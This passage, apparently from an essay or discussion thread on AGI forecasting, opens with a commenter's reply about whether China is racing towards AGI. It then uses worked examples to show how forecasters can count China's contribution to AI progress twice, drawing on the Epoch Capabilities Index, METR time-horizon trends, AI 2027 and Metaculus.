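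A commenter called garrison denied having made a bad prediction. He said he had only pointed out that a 793-page American report offered no evidence for a commissioner's claim that China was racing towards AGI. He thought R1 was impressive but had not advanced the frontier, and that a few companies pursuing AGI did not amount to a national race. He would have counted a dramatic step, such as building the centralised data centre in *AI 2027*, as evidence of one. Others argued that the main predictions still held, because China lacked compute, its government valued control, and nobody had denied that China could follow quickly.

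These replies show that the post combines different questions. It makes a good case that some people underestimated Chinese companies, but a weaker one that they misjudged the Chinese government. It also cannot show how common such mistakes were, because its writer picked examples to make a point.

Suppose a forecaster thought China was two years behind and now thinks it is seven months behind. By the earlier bell-curve estimate, this correction moves the expected date of AGI forward by only about ten days, through China's greater chance of reaching AGI first. The correction matters much more to anyone who was counting on a long American slowdown, because it cuts the longest safe delay from two years to seven months.

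### Counting China twice

Forecasters who now take China more seriously can easily count its contribution twice. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently risen by 14 points a year. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese methods and competition account for one of those points and that AGI is 42 points away. At that rate, AGI would arrive in 36 months. A forecaster who adds another point a year for China would get 33.6 months, which is 2.4 months too early because the 14 points already include China's contribution.

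Subtracting China's contribution instead gives an estimate of its effect. Without it, progress of 13 points a year would reach AGI in 38.8 months, so in this example China saves 2.8 months. The original forecast of 36 months already includes that saving and needs no adjustment unless China's contribution is about to change. The American rule on rented chips could reduce that contribution, for example, or a real crash programme could increase it.

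How much a forecast should adjust for China also depends on which trend it uses. *AI 2027* reports that METR's time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. Ten more doublings would take 70 months at the older pace and 40 at the newer one. China became a serious competitor during the faster period, but reasoning models also emerged then, so the 30-month difference does not measure China's effect alone. Forecasters may have good reason to adjust for China if they use the older trend, but the newer trend already includes most of China's effect.

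Agreement between forecasts can also lead readers to count the same evidence more than once. Kokotajlo and colleagues used METR's data, and many people who predict on Metaculus have probably read *AI 2027*. If all of them expect AGI sooner after a year of fast progress, their agreement is largely one piece of evidence, which already reflects whatever China contributed to that year's progress.
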